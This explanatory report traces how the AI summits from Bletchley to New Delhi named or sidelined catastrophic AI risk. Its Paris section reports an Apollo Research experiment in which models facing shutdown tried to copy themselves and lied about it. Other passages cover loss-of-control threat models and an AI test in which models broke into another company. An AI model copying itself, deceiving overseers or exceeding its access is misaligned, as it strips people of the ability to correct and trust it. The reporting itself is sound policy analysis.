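# International AI summits as venues for communicating catastrophic risk

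## What are the AI summits, and what would it mean for one to communicate catastrophic risk?

The AI summits are international meetings on artificial intelligence that national governments have hosted since November 2023. Heads of government, ministers, officials, researchers and the chief executives of AI companies attend them. The British government held the first at Bletchley Park. South Korea, France and India followed, and Switzerland will host the fifth in Geneva in June 2027. The British organisers mainly wanted to discuss the danger that the most capable AI systems might do harm on a very large scale. Later hosts gave more time to investment, development and access to the technology, and participants have disagreed ever since about whether the summits should return to their original purpose.

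### What catastrophic risk covers

Catastrophic risk here means the chance that AI causes harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths or the lasting loss of human control. Existential risk is the extreme case, human extinction or permanent disempowerment. Both terms mostly concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Biased hiring software, faked videos and lost jobs are real harms but fall outside catastrophic risk, and much of the disagreement over the summits is about how to divide a few days between these harms and catastrophic risk.

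One route to catastrophe is deliberate misuse, in which a person, group or state uses a model to do something previously beyond their skill, such as making a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon or mounting a cyberattack on a power grid. The other is loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a 2025 commentary by the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh for the British defence think tank RUSI, lists easier cyberattacks and bioweapons and the difficulty of controlling autonomous systems as the dangers that participants recognised at Bletchley.

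Loss of control needs more explanation than misuse, because it does not require a machine that hates anyone. Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) explains that an AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks by itself) may take dangerous or illegal steps that nobody asked for while pursuing a goal people gave it. The damage such steps can do grows as people hand agents more of the economy and more military decisions. The two routes can also combine. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggested in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that a sufficiently clever system might trick a human into making and releasing a virus. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, replied in the same article that a working pathogen depends on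 sequence, temperature and order of assembly, and that one misplaced piece ruins it.

### How likely it is

Published estimates of the odds of an AI catastrophe vary widely. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on whether AI systems keep to human intentions) at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. According to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*, he was giving his personal view, not the company's, and he regards the risk from today's models as low.

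Much lower numbers come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions). The institute asked how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, gives the medians from late spring 2026. The median superforecaster answered 0.1% by 2030, 0.88% by 2050 and 2.4% by 2100, while the median AI expert answered 0.3%, 2% and 5%.

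The gap between these figures is wider than it looks because they describe different events. Extinction would kill more than 10% of people, so the institute's event must be at least as likely as extinction over the same period. Hubinger's estimate therefore implies a more than 10% chance of the institute's event by about 2036. The median superforecaster gave it less than a tenth of that chance, with fourteen more years for it to happen.

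Some researchers object to making such forecasts at all. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News that scientific claims must be falsifiable, and that forecasts of extinction with so little detail are not. International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, partly agreed on the BBC. He said that nobody knows how to estimate the chance, though 10% within a decade did not seem unreasonable to him. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to assume rapid progress in AI, experts and superforecasters both roughly doubled their estimates. A low estimate is no reason to keep the subject off a summit's programme, since one chance in a thousand of so many deaths by 2030 is still a large risk for a government.

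### The series

| Dates | Place and host | Official name | Theme in one line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Park, United Kingdom | AI Safety Summit | Safety of frontier AI and extreme risks |
| 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul, South Korea | AI Seoul Summit | Safety again, with pledges from companies |
| 10–11 February 2025 | Paris, France | AI Action Summit | Innovation, investment and inclusion |
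| 16–20 February 2026 | New Delhi, India | India–AI Impact Summit 2026 | "Welfare for All, Happiness of All" |
| 21–22 June 2027 (planned) | Geneva, Switzerland | Geneva AI Summit 2027 | "Bridging Innovation and Trust" |

*France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the dates of the first three meetings. The dates of the fifth are in *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), a notice from BAKOM, Switzerland's communications office.

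The New Delhi summit ran from 16 to 20 February 2026, although some sources give different dates. The Indian government's programme, in Press Information Bureau's *India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), covers those five days, and Digital India's *Nationwide Momentum in Chip Design as India Prepares Workforce for AI Age* (2026) records the government's announcement on the 20th that the "five-day" meeting had concluded. Embassy of India, Manila's *AI Impact Summit 2026* gives only 19–20 February; the opening ceremony and the leaders' session took place on the 19th. Other accounts run to 21 February because the organisers kept the public exhibition open for an extra day, as IANS's *India AI Expo Summit to remain closed on Feb 19* (2026) reported.

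After Bletchley, the word "safety" disappeared from the summits' official names. Swiss officials told ThePrint that they chose the plain name "Geneva AI Summit" to suggest inclusivity and neutrality. Leaders also meet about AI outside the series, as European Union heads of government did in Dublin in November 2026.

### How a summit works

The host government does most of the organizing, and governments agree on who hosts next. For example, in January 2026 the Swiss cabinet announced that it was ready to hold a summit, had secured the money and had prepared with India, the host at the time, but it left the final decision to the New Delhi meeting, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026). In New Delhi, President Guy Parmelin announced in front of the other leaders that Switzerland would host in 2027 and the United Arab Emirates in 2028, as Swissinfo's *Switzerland to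 host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported. The cabinet has since appointed a delegate to coordinate the preparations. The government expects the main event to cost about 6 million Swiss francs and has promised that sponsors will not influence the agenda, according to a federal press release on berufsbildung-schweiz.ch.

The host of a summit chooses its theme. India's government organised its meeting around seven working themes, one of which was "Safe and Trusted AI"; the other six included skills, science, economic growth and fair access to computing power. It held eight regional conferences beforehand to gather policy ideas, and it received over 700 proposals for the main programme, according to the Press Information Bureau. The host has therefore decided roughly how much time catastrophic risk will get, and where it will be discussed, before foreign ministers and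 company executives arrive.

The host also decides who attends. According to CSIS, Britain capped Bletchley at 100 people from 30 countries, while France brought more than 1,000 people from over 100 countries to Paris. PMIndia's *PM to inaugurate India AI Impact Summit 2026 on 19 February* announced more than 20 heads of state and government, around 60 ministers and vice-ministers and over 500 AI leaders for New Delhi. Participants in a small meeting can have a technical conversation about one danger, but most of the countries that would suffer if it happened are left out, and their governments have fair reason to resent that.

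Meanwhile, officials negotiate a declaration for governments to endorse at the summit. They work by consensus, so any government can object to a phrase, and the finished text tends to contain only what no important government refused. According to RUSI, the *Times* reported before the Paris summit closed that American officials had insisted on leaving out existential risk. CSIS judges that the larger guest list also made agreement harder. It counts 29 signatories for the Bletchley declaration, 11 for Seoul and 61 for Paris. A long list of signatories is not evidence of a strong warning, because the drafters may have removed whatever would have discouraged governments from signing.

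Experts and companies also contribute material to the summits. The main expert document is the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on AI risks that governments commissioned at Bletchley and that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs. Staff of the AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks, also take part, though some institutes have since changed their names. At Seoul, a group of companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish safety frameworks, or policies for judging and limiting severe risks from their models. Each framework should set risk thresholds in advance. These are levels of capability or risk beyond which the company must not build or release a model without stated safeguards.

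Finally, nearly everyone else learns what happened through the press. Journalists choose the story, which may not be the one the host or the scientists had in mind. CSIS observed that the news from Paris was mostly about the refusal of the United States and the United Kingdom to sign, so someone who followed the summit in the newspapers could have learned mainly about a diplomatic dispute.

Summit declarations are political statements, not treaties, so a government that signs one and does nothing faces no legal penalty. The companies' pledges are also voluntary. Any pressure to comply comes from concern for reputation, or from a parliament that later writes similar commitments into law.

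### Four audiences

A warning given at a summit has at least four audiences, and they hear different things. Leaders hear the least at first hand. In New Delhi, the opening ceremony, the leaders' session and the round table of chief executives were all on one of the five days. A head of government who came for that day heard speeches by other leaders and relied on a briefing for the rest.

Officials hear more than leaders do because they read the evidence in advance and argue over the wording for weeks. They also stay in their posts after the summit. If a summit changes how a government thinks about loss of control, the change may well begin with these officials, and there will be little public evidence of it.

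Companies are an unusual audience for a warning because they build the systems and know more about them than most of the governments attending. They come partly to listen to regulators, partly to inform them and partly to sell. Apar Gupta of the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, objects to seating companies as the equals of governments. He told Krishnan (2026), in *India's AI governance push takes center stage at summit*, that this makes it normal for companies to shape the rules they must follow.

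The public mostly learns about the summits through the press, though some people attend. More than 200,000 registered online for New Delhi, according to News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit 2026 begins in New Delhi* (2026), and large crowds visited the exhibition there. On 19 February, the organisers closed the exhibition to general visitors for security reasons because the leaders were coming that day.

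### A test in four steps

A summit can fail to communicate catastrophic risk and still give its host what it wanted. France wanted investment in its AI sector, and President Emmanuel Macron announced 109 billion euros of it. The test here is narrower. It consists of four questions in order:

1. Was the risk on the agenda?
2. Did the people and texts at the summit state it accurately?
3. Did the audience's beliefs or attention change?
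4. Did anyone act on it?

It is easiest to check whether the risk was on the agenda, because programmes and declarations are public. The only pitfall is counting every event in the same city that week as part of the summit. RUSI reports that specialists gave talks on emerging security threats in hotels around Paris during the summit there. Few heads of government are likely to have attended them.

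Accuracy takes more judgement, because experts disagree and a speaker can either understate or overstate the risk. Delegates in Paris heard from the opening address onwards that they could dismiss existential risk as science fiction, which does not fit expert opinion. Presenting Hubinger's 10% as the settled view would also mislead them. An accurate statement describes how the harm might come about, gives the range of estimates, and distinguishes existing models from the ones researchers fear. This is hard to do in a five-minute speech and harder in a consensus text.

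A change of belief is hard to observe. To show one, a researcher would have to question the same people before and after the summit and compare them with similar people who had not followed it. Heads of government do not fill in such questionnaires. Members of the public do, but they hear about AI from many sources in the same week. According to Insider.gr, these fears reached the public in the two months before mid-September 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test. Ó hÉigeartaigh had suggested after the Paris summit that a major incident might draw this kind of attention. No summit took place in those two months, so a poll showing that concern rose over 2026 as a whole would be almost no evidence of the New Delhi summit's effect.

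Action, by contrast, often leaves a record, such as a law, a new institute or a published safety framework. But a summit deserves credit only for the difference it made, and nobody can observe what would have happened without it. A government may already have planned its institute. A company may publish a framework because its rivals did, without anyone there having changed their mind about the danger, so even a clear act is weak evidence that a warning got through.

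Delay makes it even harder to tell what a summit achieved. Prateek Waghre of the Tech Global Institute, a policy research group, told Krishnan that one can judge a summit's tangible outcomes only over a longer horizon. By then, other summits, elections and accidents have happened. CSIS found that many of the companies that made promises in Seoul in May 2024 had kept them by the Paris summit nine months later, but that none presented its framework there. Crediting each act to the nearest summit would have wrongly counted those frameworks as a success for Paris.

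## How did the Bletchley and Seoul summits get governments to name catastrophic risk?

The first summit grew out of warnings that AI researchers and company heads gave in the spring of 2023. On 24 May the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They discussed risks ranging from disinformation to "existential threats", according to their joint statement, the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). The following week AI experts signed a one-sentence warning that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. On 7 June Sunak announced that Britain would host a global summit on AI safety that autumn. The UK government's announcement, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence*, cited the experts' warning.

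Sunak also had reasons that had little to do with extinction. In the same announcement, officials promoted Britain's AI industry, the American company Palantir's decision to base its European AI headquarters in Britain, and the country's ability to act quickly outside the European Union. In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, Matthew Gill (2023) of the Institute for Government, a British think tank, thought that Sunak, with perhaps less than a year left in office, might see AI as his best chance of a legacy and a welcome distraction from problems at home. But Gill also thought he was sincere, since a summit on AI safety was unlikely to win many votes.

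As prime minister, Sunak wanted both to warn people about AI and to attract investment in it. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), given at the Royal Society in London six days before the Bletchley summit, he read the sentence about extinction aloud. He then told his listeners that they need not lose sleep over it and that some experts thought it would never happen. He argued for acting anyway because the consequences would be extremely serious, however unlikely they were, and because leaders should listen when the companies developing AI warn of its dangers. He did not propose new laws, and asked how anyone could write sensible ones for something they did not yet fully understand. Instead he wanted the summit to agree the first international statement about the nature of the risks, which governments could do without giving anything up.

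### Two dangers and a short guest list

British officials wrote the agenda to fit that aim. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's introduction to the meeting, focused on two dangers of frontier AI: misuse, such as help with a biological or cyberattack, and loss of control over advanced systems. Officials accepted that misinformation, discrimination and mass automation were also problems, but left them to national governments and to bodies already working on them, such as the OECD and the Council of Europe. The first of their five objectives was a shared understanding of the risks and of the need for action. Because agreement about the danger was itself a goal, delegates would have found it awkward to leave without any.

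The guest list was short for the same reason. Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, said that Bletchley Park was a small venue and that he wanted a tightly focused meeting, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). He planned for about 100 ministers, company heads, academics and civil society representatives, but about 150 people came, by the organisers' count in the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023) found that 20 of the 40 industry organisations on the published list had their headquarters in the United States. Political leaders were harder to get. Kamala Harris, then the American vice-president, did not confirm that she would come until the day of Sunak's speech, according to Gill.

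Officials also gave the guests a report on AI risk. The UK government published the three-part report in the last week of October and drew on intelligence assessments for one of the parts, according to its *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*.

The summits got governments to name catastrophic risk mainly through a discussion paper, the UK government's *Frontier AI* (2023), which described two ways in which people might lose control. In one, organisations hand more and more decisions to AI systems because the systems are cheaper or better than human staff, until taking the decisions back becomes too costly or too risky. In the other, AI systems actively increase their own influence. This would require a system to have both a disposition to reduce human control, whether from a malicious instruction or an unintended goal, and enough capability to succeed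 against countermeasures. The result would be catastrophic only if such AI systems also had some control over, for example, military or financial systems. *Frontier AI* called all this "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". It was also cautious about weapons, noting that studies had not yet established whether a chatbot gave a would-be attacker anything that a web search did not.

Government scientists consulted more than 50 experts to write the UK government's *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)* (2023). They found "insufficient evidence to rule out" an existential threat from future frontier AI, but noted that many experts thought one highly unlikely. To pose such a threat, a system would have to outpace people's defences, gain control over critical systems and avoid being switched off. They also warned that many of the experts who predicted that human-level AI was near had a commercial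 interest in it.

"Insufficient evidence to rule out" is a weak claim, since it is compatible with almost any probability above zero. This made it useful to the organisers, because a sceptical government could accept it without agreeing that the danger was likely, and would then have little reason to object to discussing it.

### What the governments agreed

The governments agreed to the Bletchley Declaration on 1 November, the first day of the summit. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) discusses frontier AI only after three paragraphs on the benefits of AI, its uses in daily life, and problems such as bias, privacy and deceptive content. The governments called all of these problems critically important.

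In the fourth paragraph of the Bletchley Declaration, governments recognised a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They wrote that substantial risks might come from intentional misuse or from unintended problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent". The governments were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about frontier AI amplifying other risks such as disinformation. They also acknowledged that the risks are hard to predict because people do not fully understand what these models can do.

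An earlier draft, dated 16 October and circulated by Britain to attendees, was blunter. The Bloomberg report *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) quoted from it.

| Draft of 16 October | Final text of 1 November |
|---|---|
| "significant, even catastrophic, harm" | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
| "the most dangerous capabilities of these AI models" | "the most significant capabilities of these AI models" |
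| "The most significant of these risks arise from" misuse or issues of control | "Substantial risks may arise from" misuse or issues of control |
| "AI systems may seek to increase their own influence and reduce human control" | "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| "potentially dangerous capabilities" | "potentially harmful capabilities" |

The drafters kept "catastrophic" but removed "dangerous" from the text entirely. Most of these changes took little away from the meaning, but the change to the sentence on control made it much less clear. Anyone could understand from the draft that the fear was of AI systems taking power from people. A minister who read the final version without a briefing might take it for a remark about software quality. It is unclear which government wanted the change. The European Commission probably did not, since Milligan and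 Deutsch reported that it wanted the agreed approach to cover loss of control.

The press may not have noticed the softening. Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) reported in its headline that the governments had signed a "Declaration Of AI’s Danger". The British government's press office also picked out the sentence about catastrophic harm for its press release, so the strongest words spread from a long and mostly positive text.

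The Bletchley Declaration does not mention extinction, although Sunak had spoken of it the week before, and it does not use the word "existential". The governments gave no estimate of how likely a catastrophe was and did not distinguish the models of 2023 from the later ones that researchers feared. They mentioned neither chemical nor nuclear weapons. They also set no binding limits, so no developer had to stop at a given level of capability, and no government promised to make one stop. Their only commitment with a date was to meet again in 2024.

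Delegates went further in conversation than in the declaration. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) contains the chairs' notes from eight round tables held on the first day. Josephine Teo, a Singaporean minister, chaired the discussion of loss of control. Her group concluded that existing models posed no existential risk, because they needed human prompting and generally failed at planning over time, but that nobody could rule out such a risk from later models. The group thought that greater restrictions on some frontier development, or even a pause, might be suitable in the near term. Its account reflects expert opinion more accurately than the declaration does, because it separates present systems from future ones and includes the disagreement. But Britain published the notes as chair of the summit, and no government signed them.

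Participants in the session on AI and society, led by Marietje Schaake of Stanford, used "existential" in a different sense, describing an "existential threat to democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness, and equality". This difference in meaning between groups at the same summit may be one more reason why drafters avoided the term.

### Why 28 countries could agree

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed the declaration, and New Zealand joined in October 2024. They could agree partly because the declaration obliged them to do very little. The governments resolved to cooperate, encouraged companies to be transparent, and included the phrases "as appropriate" or "where appropriate" five times. They also agreed that each country could classify risks according to its own circumstances and laws. This allowed both governments that opposed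 all AI regulation and those about to regulate heavily to endorse it.

The drafters also included something for nearly every government. Those that wanted growth got a sentence about "pro-innovation" regulation, those worried about human rights got a paragraph on fairness and privacy, and developing countries got one on the digital divide. Catastrophic risk was one subject among several, so a government that thought the danger remote still had reasons to want the rest of the text.

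The organisers also chose shrewdly which dangers to emphasise. They wanted governments to combat the misuse of AI by "non-state actors", such as terrorists, whom every government attending opposed. Military AI was not a main subject on either day, according to the chair's summary, so no government had to defend its own weapons programmes. Loss of control has a similar advantage, because a system that escapes human control threatens its own country as well as others.

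China's endorsement did the most to support the claim that the warning was international and not just Western. Sunak had expected criticism for inviting China, and said in his speech that no AI strategy could be serious without at least trying to engage all the leading AI powers. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences chaired the round table on unpredictable leaps in capability, whose members concluded that the promise of benefits should not be a reason to rush safety tests.

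Finally, the participants put off what they could not settle. They handed the disputed science to an expert panel under Yoshua Bengio, whose work became the International AI Safety Report. Several countries and companies separately agreed that governments should help test new models before release. According to the UK government's summary, participants left bolder ideas for later summits. Several wanted to turn voluntary commitments into law. Some suggested that, in certain circumstances, governments should presume a model dangerous until its developer proved it safe, which would require it to pass through "gates" before release. If Britain had insisted on any of these ideas at Bletchley, it would probably have had far fewer signatories.

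### Who was missing

The main complaint about Bletchley was that the wrong people were discussing the danger. Two days before it opened, more than 100 civil society organisations told Sunak in an open letter that he had sidelined the communities and workers most affected by AI, according to Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023). The signatories also objected that the event was closed and that companies were helping to shape the rules for systems they had built, according to UNI Global Union, an international federation of trade unions. Kate Bell of the Trades Union Congress, which helped to organise the letter, said AI was already influencing who got hired and fired, yet working people were excluded from the discussions. The letter also argued that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, but the complaint about who was included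 stands even if that argument is wrong.

Others made the same point about particular groups. Stephanie Hare wrote in RUSI's *Countdown to the AI Safety Summit* that the official events before the summit could not replace the expertise of labour unions, civil liberties groups and children's rights organisations. ARTICLE 19, a free-speech organisation, called the guest list "far from inclusive" in *UK AI safety must start with protecting human rights at home* and doubted whether Britain, where AI surveillance was growing, could be a role model.

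Poorer countries had a different grievance, which was that few of them were included. Only three African countries (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) and two Latin American ones (Brazil and Chile) endorsed the declaration. A minister told the UK Parliament that the signatories represented a majority of the world's population and economy. This fairly answers the charge that the summit was a small club of rich states, since India, Indonesia and China were there, but well over a hundred governments had no part in it. Participants raised the position of countries that lack the means to build advanced AI but will feel its effects. Britain and its partners also announced £80 million for AI development work with African institutions, though such funding does not give a country a say in which risks the world should worry about.

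The organisers replied that a summit with limited aims had to be small and that they had consulted widely outside it. They had held four official events beforehand, with the Royal Society, the British Academy, techUK and the Alan Turing Institute. Clifford and the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, had answered questions from the public on social media. After the summit, the government told Parliament that it had gathered views from hundreds of people and organisations in Britain (Parallel Parliament, 2023). The UK government's list of confirmed attendees, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), also included the African Commission on Human and People's Rights and well-known critics of the AI industry such as the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League.

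That list shows that Hare exaggerated when she called civil society "noticeably absent". The unions' objection still stands, because researchers who study a harm can't stand in for the people who suffer it, and a question session on LinkedIn is a poor substitute for a place in the talks. The meeting's small size is easier to defend, because with a few dozen governments and two topics, Britain obtained a sentence about catastrophic harm that China and the United States both accepted. But people more easily dismiss a warning they had no part in writing, which gave later hosts a good argument for inviting more people, who would bring more subjects.

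### What changed in Seoul

The agenda began to widen six months later at the Seoul summit, which South Korea and Britain co-chaired. Before the summit, President Yoon Suk Yeol and Sunak published a joint article about a future of "innovation, safety, and inclusivity", according to the Korea Economic Institute, a research organisation in Washington. Safety, which had given the first summit its name, was now one of three goals.

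The leaders met on 21 May 2024. In the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI*, published by the UK government (2024), they called the three goals "inter-related". They supported the new AI safety institutes, took note of the companies' Frontier AI Safety Commitments and, in an annex that the Prime Minister of Canada (2024) also published, affirmed the importance of working together on safety science. They did not describe any way in which AI might cause a catastrophe, and their warning was no stronger than the one issued at Bletchley. According to Asia Business Daily, Yoon told the meeting that risks and opportunities must be balanced, and he saw it as progress that heads of government had made this agreement, since ministers had made the one at Bletchley.

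The ministers met the next day and were much more specific. The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) recognised two sources of "severe" risk. One was a model that could meaningfully help non-state actors to develop, produce, acquire or use chemical or biological weapons. The other was a model able or inclined to evade human oversight by getting round safeguards, by manipulating and deceiving people, or by copying and adapting itself without human permission. The ministers put back much of what the drafters at Bletchley had taken out, and they described what losing control of an AI system would involve.

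However, neither they nor the leaders used the word "catastrophic". "Severe" sounds milder, but officials can work with it more easily because it leads them to ask how much harm is too much and who should measure it. Seoul's wording would suit someone who had to design a test for a model, though someone who wanted the summits to alarm the public would probably prefer Bletchley's.

| Text | Endorsed by | China | Description of the risk |
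|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, 1 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from misuse or problems of control |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders), 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | No | "the broad range of risks from AI" |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement, 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | No | Severe risks from chemical and biological weapons and from AI that evades human oversight |

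CSIS counts 11 signatories for Seoul, but that figure covers only the leaders' text. The signatories were the G7 countries, Australia, South Korea, Singapore and the European Union. No African or Latin American government was among them, although inclusivity was one of the summit's goals. The ministers' group was nearly the same as at Bletchley, with Mexico and New Zealand added and Brazil, China and Ireland missing.

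The UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists China and the Chinese Academy of Sciences as participants, but neither Seoul text explains why China is not among the signatories. The ministers' statement does not contain the phrase "democratic values", which the leaders had promised to promote and which a Chinese government would find hard to endorse. China may have objected to something else in the statement, such as the promotion of outside evaluations of frontier models, or to joining a process in which its leader had not taken part. Whatever the reason, one of the two leading AI powers did not endorse the clearest description of catastrophic danger that the summits had yet produced.

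The ministers also addressed risk thresholds, which the Bletchley Declaration had not. They planned to work with companies, researchers and civil society to identify thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model "would be severe absent appropriate mitigations". They also wanted to define the capabilities that could create such a risk. Such a threshold would make a general warning more specific, so that an official could check whether a developer had crossed it.

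The ministers set the next summit, in France, as their deadline, but they stated only an "ambition" to develop proposals for thresholds "for consideration" before then. They did not say who would write the proposals or what would happen if nobody did.

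## Why did the Paris summit of February 2025 push catastrophic risk to the margin?

France offered to host the summit that followed Seoul and named it the AI Action Summit. President Emmanuel Macron chose Anne Bouverot, a former head of the mobile phone industry's trade association, as his special envoy to organise it. She had recently co-chaired the French government's commission on AI. According to an analysis by the Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, the commission's members largely dismissed as hype the extreme risks that concerned Sunak. They also suggested that talk of such risks helped to justify rules that would keep newcomers out of the market and leave AI to a few companies, most of them American.

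Carnegie published its analysis in July 2024, seven months before the summit, so the summit's organizers doubted warnings of catastrophic risk from the start. Their doubt and France's wish to attract AI companies explain most of the outcome. Donald Trump's return to the White House and the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek made the meeting even less cautious, but both came too late to shape the agenda.

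### Safety in one track of five

The organisers gave their reasons in the French government's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*. They wrote that only seven countries took part in all the major international discussions of AI, and that 119 took part in none. People they consulted around the world did not want to be passive consumers of AI services, and developing countries wanted access to the technology without losing their independence. France therefore made India co-chair, consulted 800 companies and civil society organisations, and brought more than 700 people into the working groups that prepared the meeting. This largely answered the main complaint about Bletchley, that too few people had a say.

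French officials divided the summit's work into five tracks: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety was part of "Trust in AI", led by Guillaume Poupard, a former head of France's cybersecurity agency. The French government promised that the summit would address AI's effect on cybersecurity and "the serious risks that could result from malicious use". It also promised to review companies' voluntary commitments. But Poupard's group also had to cover disinformation, ethics and discrimination, and its sessions ran at the same time as those of the other four tracks.

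On paper, the organisers kept misuse, one of the two routes to catastrophe that the Bletchley summit had focused on, but left out the other, loss of control. "There's no evidence of that risk today," Bouverot told an interviewer shortly before the Paris summit.

Bouverot was overstating her case. In December 2024 Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models, had reported an experiment in which leading models were threatened with shutdown in an invented scenario. Some tried, without success, to copy themselves to another server, and some lied about it when the researchers questioned them. This was evidence that a model might try to escape human control, though not that any existing model could do so. Her remark also covered only existing models, whereas the delegates at Bletchley had worried mainly about future ones.

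The organisers filled the programme with uses of AI. They planned the first day, 10 February, around "solutions offered by artificial intelligence". Leaders met on the 11th in the Grand Palais, while companies and investors held a Business Day at Station F, a large centre for start-ups. The press kit has four pages on France's attractions as a place to develop AI before it explains what the summit was for. These attractions included tax credits, nuclear electricity for data centres and a bill to speed up planning permission for them.

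The main announcements also concerned money. Macron announced €109 billion of investment, largely from abroad, including €20 billion from the Canadian firm Brookfield and up to €50 billion from the United Arab Emirates, according to Mind the Product's *French AI summit signals shift from cooperation to competition* (2025). RUSI reported that European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen then announced a €200 billion fund for AI in Europe. Euronews (2025) compared the event, where a DJ closed the first day, to a tech fair or a festival.

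The speeches in the main hall could have left a delegate with the impression that the great danger of AI was adopting it too slowly. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google, told the audience that "The biggest risk could be missing out", according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025). Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, also called for faster progress. Macron said the summit's purpose was for humanity "to go faster, to innovate", in a speech published by Vie publique, a French government website.

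### Bouverot on science fiction

Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* accuses Bouverot of dismissing existential risks as "science fiction", and other critics have repeated the charge. Her recorded words are milder. At the opening ceremony she said it was "high time that we move from science fiction to the real world" of applying AI, according to China Daily's *AI action summit opens in Paris* (2025), a sentence that does not mention extinction or loss of control. She had used almost the same phrase in her introduction to the press kit, where she wrote about making AI less mysterious to the public by showing its uses.

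Still, the critics probably understood her correctly. In the interview before the summit, she had described the time of the Bletchley meeting, when ChatGPT was new, as "a bit of a science fiction moment". Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet report in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* that the organisers also hung banners reading "AI Science, not Science Fiction" in the main hall. Listeners who knew the focus of the Bletchley meeting would have had little doubt which fears she meant.

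Campos and Touzet quote the phrase "exaggerated anxieties" as the summit's view of AI risks, but they do not name a speaker, so their account does not establish that Bouverot said it.

She acknowledged that AI was risky, telling French Tech Journal in *Global AI Summit Aims to Bridge Digital Divide and Promote 'AI Biodiversity'* that "we need to do everything we can to mitigate the risks." Her stated objection, The News International reported, was to "talking only about the risks". Many people who worry about extreme risks would agree with her, but she did not schedule the one serious discussion of loss of control in the main programme that would have satisfied them.

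### What the leaders' statement left out

Officials finished the governments' declaration before the leaders arrived. All EU member states had voted to endorse it by the evening of 6 February, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2025). The next day, the Council sent them the declaration, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), with only "a minor update in the title". Transformer had obtained a draft the week before the summit and found the final text identical. The discussions in Paris on 10 and 11 February therefore cannot explain the wording.

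The statement is 799 words long by the count of the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, who wrote that "You had to squint to find anything safety related". In the version published by the Prime Minister of Canada, safety is fourth among the six qualities the leaders wanted AI to have: "human rights based, human-centric, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". The leaders also commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety, but they did not explain what the dangers were.

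| | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 | Paris statement, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scale of possible harm | "serious, even catastrophic, harm" | Not mentioned |
| Dangerous misuse | Particular concern about cybersecurity and biotechnology | Not mentioned |
| Loss of control | "unintended issues of control" | Not mentioned |
| Risk thresholds | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, although ministers in Seoul had hoped for proposals by this date |
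| Companies' safety promises | Encouragement to be transparent | Leaders "note" the voluntary commitments |
| Risks that governments promise to work on | Safety risks of frontier AI | Risks to "information integrity" |
| Endorsed by | 28 countries and the EU | About 60 countries, the EU and the African Union |

The leaders mentioned no CBRN weapons in the Paris statement, not even the chemical and biological weapons that ministers had named in Seoul.

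The verb "note" also matters, because diplomats choose carefully between verbs such as "welcome", "endorse" and "note". According to an analysis on the website of eTrade for all, a development partnership, "noted" is a term that "falls just short of ignoring". The leaders of about 60 countries thus acknowledged that companies had promised to limit severe risks, but expressed no view on whether the companies should keep those promises.

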